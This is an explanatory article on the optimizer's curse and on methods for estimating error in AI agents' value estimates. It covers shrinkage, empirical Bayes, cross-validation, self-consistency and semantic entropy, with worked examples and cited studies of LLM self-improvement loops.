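# Estimating the uncertainty of an AI agent's own value judgments

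## Why does an agent need to know how wrong its value estimates are?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program or booking a trip. Many recent agents use a language model to assess the situation, propose possible next steps and choose one. To choose, the model must judge how good the result of each step would be, either by giving it a number or only by ranking the options. These judgments are called value estimates, and they can be wrong.

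The textbook rule for choosing under uncertainty is to take the action with the highest expected value, meaning the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. An agent can't follow this rule exactly because it has only estimates of the expected values. If it simply takes the action with the highest estimate, it will tend to choose one it has overrated. A mathematically simple correction exists, but it requires the typical size of the error in each estimate, which agents don't have by default. An agent might estimate this size by answering the same question many times, consulting other models, stating how sure it is, or using a record of how earlier actions turned out. How accurate the error estimate must be depends on how the correction uses it.

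### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options are each worth exactly 0. An analyst who does not know this estimates each value separately. The estimates are unbiased, so their errors average out to zero over many attempts, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the estimates are 0.4, −1.1 and 0.9, the analyst takes the third option, expects 0.9 and gets 0. Over many attempts, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by that amount on average. This happens even though each estimate is unbiased, because the analyst always picks the highest one.

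The overestimate grows with the number of options, though ever more slowly. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four, and 1.54 for ten. For thirty it is about 2, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). An agent that drafts more plans before acting is therefore more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to greatly overestimate one of them.

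The proof takes one line. Write V for an estimate and u for a true value, and let p be the option the agent picks and b the option that is truly best. Then

V(p) − u(p) ≥ V(p) − u(b) ≥ V(b) − u(b).

The left inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as p, and the right one holds because the agent picked the option with the highest estimate. The last term averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and which option is truly best does not depend on them. So the average overestimate of the pick cannot be negative, however the errors are distributed.

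The curse is worst when the three options are equally good, because then their estimates differ only by error. When the options differ in value, the best one is more often chosen because it is better. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a mistake in the simulation made the curse look much milder than it is. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures. When the options are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed. When they are two standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best one 92% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.21 on average.

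The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each of which an analyst rates too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one rating is too high 75% of the time, so the option the analyst picks looks better than it is on average. If the errors always go the same way, both ratings are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the pick's rating is right on average. An agent that misjudges every available action by the same amount still picks the best one, though it is wrong about how well that action will turn out.

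An agent can overestimate an option's value and still be right to choose it. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the highest-rated option may well be the best one to take, and that the mistake is to believe its rating. He also accepts a reader's comparison with the winner's curse in auctions, where the contractor who wins a job with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost. The three-option example assumes that every estimate is equally unreliable. When some estimates are less reliable than others, the optimizer's curse can lead the agent to choose a worse option as well as overestimate its value.

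The effect also appears in language-model agents. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite another agent's scaffold, the program that feeds information to the language model and runs its tools. They scored each version on a small set of tasks and kept the one with the highest score, which they identify as an instance of the optimizer's curse. On AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in simulated phone apps, the winning version passed 93.3% of the 45 tasks used for selection but only 79.6% of 372 fresh ones. Harder tasks cannot explain the drop, because the original scaffold passed more of the fresh tasks (69.4%) than of the selection tasks (60.0%). The winner's improvement over the original was therefore 33 percentage points on the selection tasks but only about 10 on the fresh ones. On a benchmark of command-line work, the winner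 from a simpler version of the method gained 7.5 points on the selection tasks and lost 0.7 on the fresh ones. Selection may not account for all of this, because the coding agent also studied failures on the selection tasks before each rewrite and could have tailored the scaffold to them.

### Discounting each estimate by its own error

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to mix each estimate with what the agent would have expected before making it. Suppose that actions of the kind in question are worth m on average and that their true values spread around m with a standard deviation of t. This is the prior. The agent then produces an estimate V whose error has a standard deviation of s. If both spreads follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, Bayes' rule gives the prior a weight of 1/t² and the estimate a weight of 1/s², and the weighted average simplifies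 to

adjusted value = m + w(V − m), where w = t²/(t² + s²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate toward the prior mean. A perfect estimate has s = 0 and w = 1, so it keeps its full value. When the error s is as large as the spread of true values t, w is one half and the estimate moves halfway back to m. Because w depends only on the ratio of s to t, a class of options with twice the error and twice the spread of true values should get the same discount, as the blogger titotal (2026) points out in *The best cause will disappoint you*.

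An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the agent knows only the estimate, so it needs the average true value of actions that receive that estimate. The adjusted value is this average. Since the agent selects only on the estimates, selection cannot inflate it. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay objected that the adjustment only produces new estimates with the same problem. This objection fails if m, t and s are right, but it has considerable force if they are wrong. An agent working from a bad guess at s may do worse than one that makes no correction.

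Suppose an agent has m = 5 and t = 3. It rates action A at 10, with an error of s = 2, and action B at 12, with an error of s = 6. A might be a routine step and B a clever plan in an unfamiliar system. For A, w = 9/(9 + 4) = 0.69, and the adjusted value is 5 + 0.69 × 5 = 8.46. For B, w = 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2, and the adjusted value is 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.4. The agent should take A, although it gave B the higher rating. If the errors are independent, there is still about a one in four chance that B is the better action.

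If the agent instead misjudges its own reliability and believes that s = 2 for both actions, B's adjusted value becomes 9.85, and the agent takes B. It takes B only if it estimates B's error to be below about 3.03.

| Error the agent assumes | Adjusted value of A | Adjusted value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for A, 6 for B (correct) | 8.46 | 6.40 | A |
| 2 for both | 8.46 | 9.85 | B |
| 4.47 for both | 6.55 | 7.17 | B |

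In the bottom row, the agent knows its average error variance exactly (the mean of 4 and 36 is 20, and the square root of 20 is 4.47), but it still chooses B. When every action has the same prior and the same s, the formula multiplies every estimate's distance from m by the same w, so the ranking stays the same. Even exact knowledge of its average error therefore makes the agent's forecasts less extreme without changing which of those actions it chooses. To choose better, it has to know which of its estimates are worse than others.

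The absolute size of s does matter, however, if the agent can also take an action C that it knows to be worth exactly 9, such as a standard repair at a fixed price. A's raw rating of 10 is higher than that, but its adjusted value of 8.46 is lower. A is the better choice only if its error is below 1.5. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's essay made up a similar game. One box certainly holds 50 coins. Nine others have labels that are off by the difference between two throws of a twenty-sided die, and the highest label reads 60. Each of the nine holds 45 coins, so a player who trusts the labels expects ten more coins than the first box holds and gets five fewer.

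titotal simulated how unequal errors affect a charity evaluator that compares thirty programmes by the lives they save per million dollars. The true values came from one distribution with a standard deviation of 100. The error had a standard deviation of 50 for half the programmes, the "grounded" ones, and 200 for the "speculative" half. Going by the raw estimates, the evaluator chose a speculative programme 93% of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. Ignoring the speculative half altogether saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinkage gave the grounded estimates a weight of 0.8 and the speculative ones 0.2. With these weights, the evaluator chose a grounded programme about 90% of the time, picked the right group about 75% of the time, and saved more lives than with any of the simpler policies.

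The simulation worked so well because its author had set both spreads and could plug them into the formula. Outside a simulation, nobody observes the true values, and the spread of the estimates reflects both real differences and error. titotal adds that the errors may be correlated, in which case a correction that assumes independence will overshoot, and that the result depends on how often extreme values occur. Professional evaluators have run into these difficulties. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, makes no explicit correction for the curse, but it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence for their main effect rests almost entirely on one experiment. With a prior mean of zero, the formula would give the same discount if the error were about 2.6 times the spread of true values. GiveWell did not derive its discount this way, but it is the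 right type of discount because it is fitted to the weakness of one particular estimate.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent can be unsure of a result because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the result depends on chance (aleatoric uncertainty). More information would reduce only epistemic uncertainty. The error s in the shrinkage formula is epistemic. For example, a bet that pays 20 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin has a true value of 10. An agent that rates it at 10 has made no error, even though every outcome will differ from the rating by 10. If the agent did not know how the coin was weighted, its rating could be wrong, and s would be above zero.

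A standard formula separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by comparing several models that all fit the available data. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) writes it in terms of entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Total entropy equals the average entropy of the individual models (the aleatoric part) plus a term for the disagreement between them (the epistemic part). Suppose two models are equally plausible. If both give an action a 50% chance of success, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one is certain of success and the other is certain of failure, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

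Some researchers question this way of dividing uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, note that when two models flatly disagree, epistemic uncertainty is maximal if measured by disagreement but almost zero if measured by how many models remain plausible. They also argue that the two kinds of uncertainty become harder to separate once an agent can act. A vague request looks irreducibly ambiguous until the agent asks what the user meant. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about unreliable tools, whose noise an agent can sometimes reduce by repeating the query. For choosing among actions, the narrower practical question is how far off the agent's estimate of the average result could be.

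### Scoring a statement of confidence

Evaluating how well an agent judges its own reliability requires a way to score those judgments. The usual measures apply to probabilities of yes-or-no events, such as "this action will succeed".

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent gives 100 actions an 80% chance of success and 80 of them succeed, it is calibrated at that level. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts the agent's claims into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its bin. An agent might make half its claims at 90% confidence and half at 60%. If 70% of the first group and 60% of the second come true, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice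 of bins can change which of two methods scores better.

Discrimination is whether confidence is higher for cases that turn out right than for cases that turn out wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right case received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right cases had confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong cases had 0.7 and 0.3, the right case ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

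The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. A stated probability of 80% scores 0.04 if the action succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

It is easy to have one of the two properties without the other. For example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its easy tasks and 30% of its hard ones, with equal numbers of each, might report its confidence in any of three ways.

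| Confidence on easy / hard tasks | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 / 0.3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 / 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

An agent that always reports its overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help distinguish good predictions from bad ones, as Lin and colleagues observe of any constant forecast. The overconfident agent in the bottom row is worse calibrated but more useful, because it separates easy tasks from hard ones, and someone with a record of its results could rescale its numbers to correct the overconfidence.

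Both properties also apply when an agent estimates the error in its value estimates. A calibrated s matches the size of the agent's actual errors; if they are normally distributed, about 68% of them should be smaller than s in magnitude. An s that discriminates is larger where the errors are larger. The agent that assumed 4.47 for both actions was calibrated on average but did not discriminate between them, so it chose wrongly between A and B.

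### Predicting the result and judging its worth

An agent can mispredict what an action will lead to or misjudge how good or bad the result would be, and either mistake alone can make a harmful action look worth taking. Suppose an agent running short of disk space considers deleting a folder of old files. It predicts a 95% chance that nobody needs them, and it values deletion at 10 if nobody does and −100 if somebody does. Its estimate is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so deletion looks better than doing nothing. If the true chance is 90%, the value is actually −1. If the prediction is right but losing needed files should be valued at −300, the value is −5.5.

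Research on agents tends to study either their predictions or the reliability of their value judgments. On prediction, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* that language models overestimate how often plans succeed when the outcome also depends on what others do. Chen and colleagues come close to combining the two in a coding agent that keeps a written list of beliefs about how a change will affect behaviour, and separate beliefs about how far to trust the scoring of the result.

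A poor action does not prove that the estimate behind it was poor. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge had language models navigate simple grid worlds described in text. They measured the models' beliefs about the state of the world from the models' reports and internal activity, and separately inferred the values of actions by working out which values would explain the models' behaviour. The models often represented the relevant facts and values more reliably than they acted on them. Someone who judges an agent's estimates only by its choices could therefore blame an estimate for an error that arose in acting on it.

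Experience also corrects the agent's probability estimate more readily than its value estimate. If the agent deletes a hundred such folders and ten turn out to have mattered, the count shows that the 95% was too high. It doesn't show whether −100 was the right value, because the log records only that files were lost, and somebody still has to judge how bad that was.

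## How can the error variance be estimated at all?

An agent that has rated thirty possible actions can compute the variance of its ratings, but it cannot get the error variance from that alone. If the true values have a standard deviation of t, and the errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of s, the variance of the ratings is t² + s². Many pairs of t and s give the same total. For example, a variance of 25 could come from t = 4 and s = 3 or from t = 3 and s = 4. Rating more actions would make the estimate of the total more precise, but it would not show how much of that total is error.

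The two pairs can lead to different choices. Suppose that actions of this kind are worth 5 on average and the agent rates its favourite at 12. If t = 4 and s = 3, shrinkage keeps 64% of the rating's distance from the average, and the adjusted value is 9.48. If t = 3 and s = 4, it keeps 36%, and the adjusted value is 7.52. If the agent could instead make a standard repair worth exactly 9, it should choose its favourite when s is 3 and the repair when s is 4, although its ratings look the same in both cases.

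Researchers who pool the results of published studies face the same question. *Measurement Error, Meta-analysis and Missing Values* describes the two standard approaches. A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that all the variation between results is measurement error (t = 0), while a random-effects one allows some of it to come from real differences. These researchers can usually use the standard error that each study reports, which is computed from the variation among its participants. A rating on its own has no standard error attached, so the agent has to get one another way.

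### Assuming the error or learning it from outcomes

The quickest solution is to assume a value for s. An agent that takes s to be 3 subtracts 9 from 25, gets 16, and concludes that t is 4. Similarly, in the example model in *Bayesian measurement error model*, a guide for users of the statistical language Stan, the user enters the standard deviation of the noise, and the program estimates the average and spread of the true values. This is reasonable for a thermometer whose manufacturer has tested it. If nobody has tested the agent's judgment, the assumed s is a guess, and any error in it causes an error in the estimate of t.

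A wrong guess also cancels the guarantee that shrinkage removes the optimizer's curse. According to the blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), the proof that adjusted values are unbiased holds only if the true values come from the prior that the agent uses. If that prior is much too wide, shrinkage barely changes the ratings, so the agent still picks the highest one and overestimates it. The post adds that people's priors tend to be too wide because they reflect ignorance, which leaves part of the bias in place.

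*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that the data for a proper correction usually don't exist. An evaluator can always assume a prior without such data, but the choice of prior can change the decision. In the example above, the same ratings support opposite choices under two plausible values of s.

A record of outcomes is better evidence. If the agent can later observe what its actions were worth, it can estimate s² from the average squared gap between rating and result, without knowing t. It has to subtract the variance due to chance from this average, because chance can make a result differ from even a correct rating. The record also covers only the actions that the agent took, which are the ones it tends to overrate. titotal adds that good records of predicted and actual results tend to exist where the uncertainty is already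 low.

### Measuring noise by repetition

An agent without a record can sometimes measure the same thing several times. *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu, 2005) uses the example of choosing between two methods of teaching mathematics in each of many school districts. Each method has a true average test score in each district, but an evaluator sees only a few pupils' scores. In the paper's two-level model, pupils' scores vary around the district's true average for a method, and these true averages vary around the method's overall average.

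This structure lets the evaluator separate error from real differences step by step. Suppose there are three scores for each method in each district.

1. The scores within a district vary only because of noise. If their variance is 27, the average of three scores has an error variance of 27/3 = 9, so s = 3.
2. The district averages vary because of both noise and real differences. If their variance is 25, the real differences account for 25 − 9 = 16, so t = 4.
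3. The average of all districts gives the prior mean.
4. The evaluator can now shrink each district's average toward that mean, keeping 16/25, or 64%, of the distance.

Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, because the prior comes from the data. Rogard and colleagues use a fuller version called hierarchical Bayes. They draw many values for t and the noise that fit the data and average the results over them, instead of using a single value for each.

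Three scores are far too few to measure the noise in one district. If the noise is normally distributed, the standard error of the variance estimate is as large as the variance itself. The method works because it pools the districts. Twenty districts and two methods give 40 groups of three scores, which reduces the standard error to about 16% of the variance. Pooling assumes that the noise is the same in every group, so an agent that pools its ratings this way learns only its average error variance.

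Rogard and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 20 districts and three scores per method. They predicted how well pupils would do if each district used the method that looked better there. Predictions from shrunken averages were less biased and less variable than predictions from raw averages. A bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias by simulating new data and then subtracts it, removed about as much bias as shrinking did. But it made the predictions so much more variable that their mean squared error was higher than with no correction.

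However, shrinkage did not always improve the choices, particularly when the two methods were almost equally good on average and the scores were noisy. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that an agent with the right prior chooses at least as well, on average, by its adjusted values as by its raw ones. Shrinkage therefore probably failed to help in those cases because the simulated evaluator had to estimate the prior from so few scores.

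Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* that his team did this work independently of Smith and Winkler, although both teams used hierarchical models. Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options with unequal errors, while Gelman's team studied many choices between two options. Gelman considers Smith and Winkler's paper the better one.

### Errors that repetition cannot reveal

The step-by-step method requires each new measurement to bring a fresh, independent error. Pupils' scores may come close to this, but an agent's repeated judgments of one action need not. The agent's j-th estimate of action i has three parts:

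estimate = uᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here uᵢ is the action's true value, bᵢ is the error shared by all the agent's judgments of that action, and eᵢⱼ is an independent error that changes from one judgment to the next. If the agent has misread a file, for instance, every estimate that relies on the misreading will be off in the same direction. Averaging n judgments divides the variance of the independent error by n but does not change the shared error. The judgments differ only in eᵢⱼ, so their spread does not reflect bᵢ.

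Suppose the true values and the shared errors each have a standard deviation of 3, the independent errors have a standard deviation of 4, and the agent averages 16 judgments of each action. The error variance of each average is 9 + 16/16 = 10, but the agent sees only the independent part and estimates it as 1. The variance of the averages across actions is 9 + 10 = 19. The agent subtracts 1 and attributes the remaining 18 to real differences, although half of that is shared error. It therefore keeps 18/19, or 95%, of each average's distance from the overall mean, when it should keep 9/19, or 47%. With 1,600 judgments of each action, it would keep almost 100%, when it should keep about 50%.

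The same difficulty appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns values from the rewards that its actions bring. Such programs often compute the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the situation it leads to. An error in that estimate affects the computed value of every action that leads there. *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample Efficient Experimentation* (2026) points out that the program cannot separate this shared error from the true value using the computed values alone, and that treating the error as independent noise would wrongly assume that it averages away. Its method therefore estimates only the independent part of the error and leaves the shared part as a bias, which disappears only as the value estimates for later situations become accurate.

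### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows how well a system can estimate its own noise under good conditions. The main experiments used two small Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The models sorted questions by the type of answer they sought (TREC), sorted bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77) or solved grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each model started with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In every round, the model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. A program scored each version on a small test set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule that Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. Every round used the same test items.

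Hu and Tang scored the instructions on 600 separate items to find out how good they really were. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and the task, so a high score on the small test set was often luck.

The test results provide enough information to estimate this luck. Each item shows whether the new instruction turned a wrong answer into a right one, did the reverse or made no difference. Suppose the instruction fixes two of 16 answers and breaks one, for a net gain of one item, or 6.25 percentage points. Based on the variation among the 16 results, this gain has a standard error of about 10.7 points, so the instruction could easily be harmful. If the same proportions held over 256 items, the standard error would be 2.7 points.

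All four rewrites share part of this error because the program compares each of them with the same current instruction. If that instruction happened to do well on these 16 items, all four gains look too small. The shared part cancels when the program compares the rewrites with one another, so Hu and Tang measure the remaining noise from the items on which two rewrites got different results. They subtract this noise from the variance of the four measured gains, which leaves the variance due to real differences between the rewrites. This is the same calculation as in the school districts, with test items in place of pupils. The program can repeat it every round and pool the results.

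The correction was accurate on average. With 16 items, the winning rewrite's measured advantage over its round's average was 5.0 points larger than its advantage on the separate items. After the program shrank the measured advantages using only its own test results, the difference was within 0.6 points. Individual runs were much less reliable. The estimated share of an advantage to keep, which lies between 0 and 1, had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 across runs. This estimate was also too high where the rewrites barely differed, partly because the subtraction can give a negative variance, which the program replaces with zero. These tests used small subsets of a 256-item test set that had guided the choice of instructions, so they do not fully reproduce a program that has only 16 items.

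Hu and Tang then asked whether knowing the noise leads to better decisions. Their Bayesian rule accepts a rewrite only if its adjusted gain is positive, which is hard to achieve when most rewrites are harmful. In a pilot run on TREC with the smaller model, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If a measured gain has an independent error of 10.7 points, as in the example above, the shrinkage formula makes the adjusted gain positive only when the measured gain exceeds about 21 points, or at least four more correct answers on a 16-item test.

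The Bayesian rule made better single decisions than greedy acceptance. When each decision used 16 fresh items, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. Over complete runs that reused the test items, however, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.1 points over 32 pairs of runs. None of the other rules Hu and Tang tested reliably beat greedy acceptance over complete runs either.

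Hu and Tang suggest that when an instruction wins partly by luck, it is hard to beat on the same items, so greedy acceptance becomes more cautious without any correction. They found signs of this but did not isolate the cause. Limited pilot data may also have hurt the Bayesian rule. It did worst on GSM8K, 5.7 points below greedy acceptance, and its prior for that task came from a single pilot run.

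Reusing the items also makes the system's reports of its own progress too optimistic. With 16 items, the final instruction's test score exceeded its accuracy on the separate items by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and the task. With 256 items the difference was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang compared several ways to estimate the total gain over the original instruction. These are the errors, in percentage points, over 151 runs with 16 test items:

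| Estimate of the total gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the reused items | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same, after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Score on 16 fresh items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Score on 64 fresh items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |

Shrinkage almost eliminated the average error and was as accurate as a test on 16 fresh items. But in the greedy runs, the errors for particular combinations of model and task ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. These errors arise because chance raises or lowers the current instruction's measured score, which shifts the measured gains of all the new rewrites together. Comparing the rewrites with each other therefore can't reveal the shift. Testing on fresh items can, but even the 64-item test had a typical error of 5.7 points, when the average true gain was only 6.2.

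The problem is not limited to small models or to this program. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a widely used tool that improves instructions automatically, with newer Qwen models. When GEPA started from an already good instruction and used 16 test items, its scores implied a 25-point gain on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Where GEPA's overestimates were large, a formula based on the item-level noise predicted only about half to nine-tenths of their size.

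### Choosing on one half of the data and evaluating on the other

An agent can remove the bias without knowing s if it has two independent sets of measurements. It chooses the option that looks best in one set and takes its forecast of that option's value from the other. Luck in the first set affects which option the agent chooses, but it is independent of luck in the second set, so the chosen option's rating in the second set is right on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives the short proof.

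The drawback is that the agent uses only part of the data to choose. Suppose two options differ in value by 1, and each estimate would have a standard error of 1 if it used all the data. The agent would then choose the better option 76% of the time. With half the data, each estimate has a standard error of 1.41, and the agent chooses correctly 69% of the time. Its forecast of the chosen option's value is unbiased but also has a standard error of 1.41.

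Cross-validation reduces the waste by repeating the split, setting aside a different part of the data each time. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, note that with only a few parts the estimates are too pessimistic, because each round's decision uses less data than the final one will. Setting aside one observation at a time avoids most of this pessimism, but the agent must then solve the decision problem once per observation. They propose a formula that estimates the bias directly. It requires mathematical knowledge of the objective function and of the rule that turns data into a decision, which a language model's judgment does not provide.

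Whether splitting the data is worthwhile depends on how different the options are. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of something to different users. Cross-fitting, which splits the data and then swaps the roles of the parts, gave the least biased forecasts when the versions were about equally good, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they differed greatly. Berman and colleagues recommend using the uncorrected estimates from all the data to choose a version, and warn that removing the bias can make a forecast so variable that a company can no longer tell whether the winner beats its current version.

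Hu and Tang also split their test items. Their program chose a rewritten instruction using one half and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. With 16 items, complete runs ended 1.6 points below runs that used greedy acceptance, a difference that could be due to chance. Each half had only eight items, and the program reused both in every round, so the second half was no longer independent of earlier choices.

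Splitting also doesn't stop the agent from favouring options with noisier estimates, although its forecasts for those options will be right on average. If both halves share an error, the forecast will contain it too.

### Judging an action that has no score

Hu and Tang's programs had far more information than an agent usually has. Each rewrite produced at least 16 results, and an answer key showed which were right. The items were drawn at random from a large collection, so chance affected each one mostly independently. Hundreds of further items were available to check the estimates, and nobody had to judge how good a correct answer was. Even so, the estimates from single runs were imprecise. Hu and Tang did not test agents that carry out long tasks, but they expect random variation in such agents' behaviour to add noise.

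An agent deciding whether to delete a particular folder has only one case and no correct answer to check its judgment against. If it deletes the folder and nobody complains, it still may not know whether anyone needed the files, and it never sees what would have happened if it had kept them. It can produce more ratings by judging the deletion again, but this is like marking the same exam answer 16 times, whereas Hu and Tang's programs marked answers to 16 different questions. If the agent has overlooked that another program uses the folder, it may overlook this every time, and its ratings will agree closely but be wrong.

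The agent could instead treat the deletion as one of many similar actions and estimate the error variance from its errors on the others. This assumes that the present case resembles the earlier ones. An agent that has cleared hundreds of temporary folders on one company's servers may have a good estimate of its error there. That estimate could be far too low when the agent first works in a hospital's records system, where it has no earlier deletions to compare.

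## Does agreement among repeated answers or different models show that an estimate is right?

An agent without a record of past outcomes can still ask its language model the same question several times. The model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time and chooses each partly at random, so repeated answers can differ. A setting called the temperature controls how random these choices are. The amount by which the answers differ is called the sampling spread. It is the easiest error estimate to get, because it needs no second model and no answer key. If a question has one right answer and the model gives several different ones, some of them must be wrong, but it is much less clear what to conclude when the model always gives the same answer.

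### Counting answers and grouping them by meaning

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced a method in which they prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled 40 lines of reasoning, and took the most common final answer. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

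They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer was strongly correlated with accuracy, and suggested using this share to estimate uncertainty. It provided information that the model's own probabilities did not, since those were nearly the same for correct and incorrect solutions.

Counting works only if a program can tell whether two answers match, which is easy for numbers and hard for sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers by meaning:

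1. They sample ten answers to a question from one model.
2. A language model compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question asks for the capital of France.
3. They compute the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, each group's probability is its share of the ten answers.

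If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. Two groups of five give 1 bit, and ten different meanings give 3.3 bits. Without the grouping, differences in wording would count as uncertainty. Over 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed from the wording. The grouping sometimes makes mistakes. In one case it separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, although both were correct.

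Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one try and a similar, wrong one on the next. They state that the method does not detect errors shared by all of a model's answers, such as a common misconception learned from its training data. An AUROC of 0.79 shows that independent errors, which vary from one answer to the next, are common in trivia and similar questions, but it does not show how common shared errors are.

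### How much of the error repetition reveals

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured both parts. It used 529 questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Fifteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, gave 2.51 million answers, or about 350 per model and question. Error was measured in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1, and one a hundred times too low has an error of −2. Depending on the model, only 12% to 34% of answers were within a factor of about three of the truth (half an order of magnitude).

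For each model, they split the error of the j-th answer to question i into three parts:

error = μ + cᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, cᵢ is the additional shared error on question i, and eᵢⱼ is the independent error. Let A be the variance of cᵢ across questions and B the average variance of eᵢⱼ. The share of the error variance that recurs in every answer is then

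r = A/(A + B),

which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. Its median over the 15 models was 0.906.

This number determines how much a model's repeated answers are worth. The average of N answers has an error variance of A + B/N. Fully independent answers would achieve the same variance with a smaller number, the effective number of answers:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

For 30 answers and r = 0.906, the effective number of independent answers is 30/27.3, or 1.10. It can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.10, so a thousand answers would give hardly any more information than thirty.

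Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single answer, and by 5.4% for the model that gained most. If each answer had kept the size of its error but had been equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The thirty answers did not influence one another, and they performed almost exactly like answers drawn separately. Averaging helped so little because nearly all the error was the same in every answer.

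All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at about two million. This tendency explained a median of 17% of the shared variance A, and the rest was specific to the question.

#### Changing the spread without changing the error

Discussion among copies of a model made them agree more closely without making them much more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of five copies answer alone, then read one another's answers and revise their own twice. The typical disagreement within a team, measured by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers), fell by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended up with the same number on at least half the questions. The variance within teams fell by only about 20%, because some answers remained far from the rest.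 The standard deviation of the shared error stayed at 2.64 orders of magnitude. The team's final estimate was only 2.1% more accurate than a single answer and took fifteen times as much computation.

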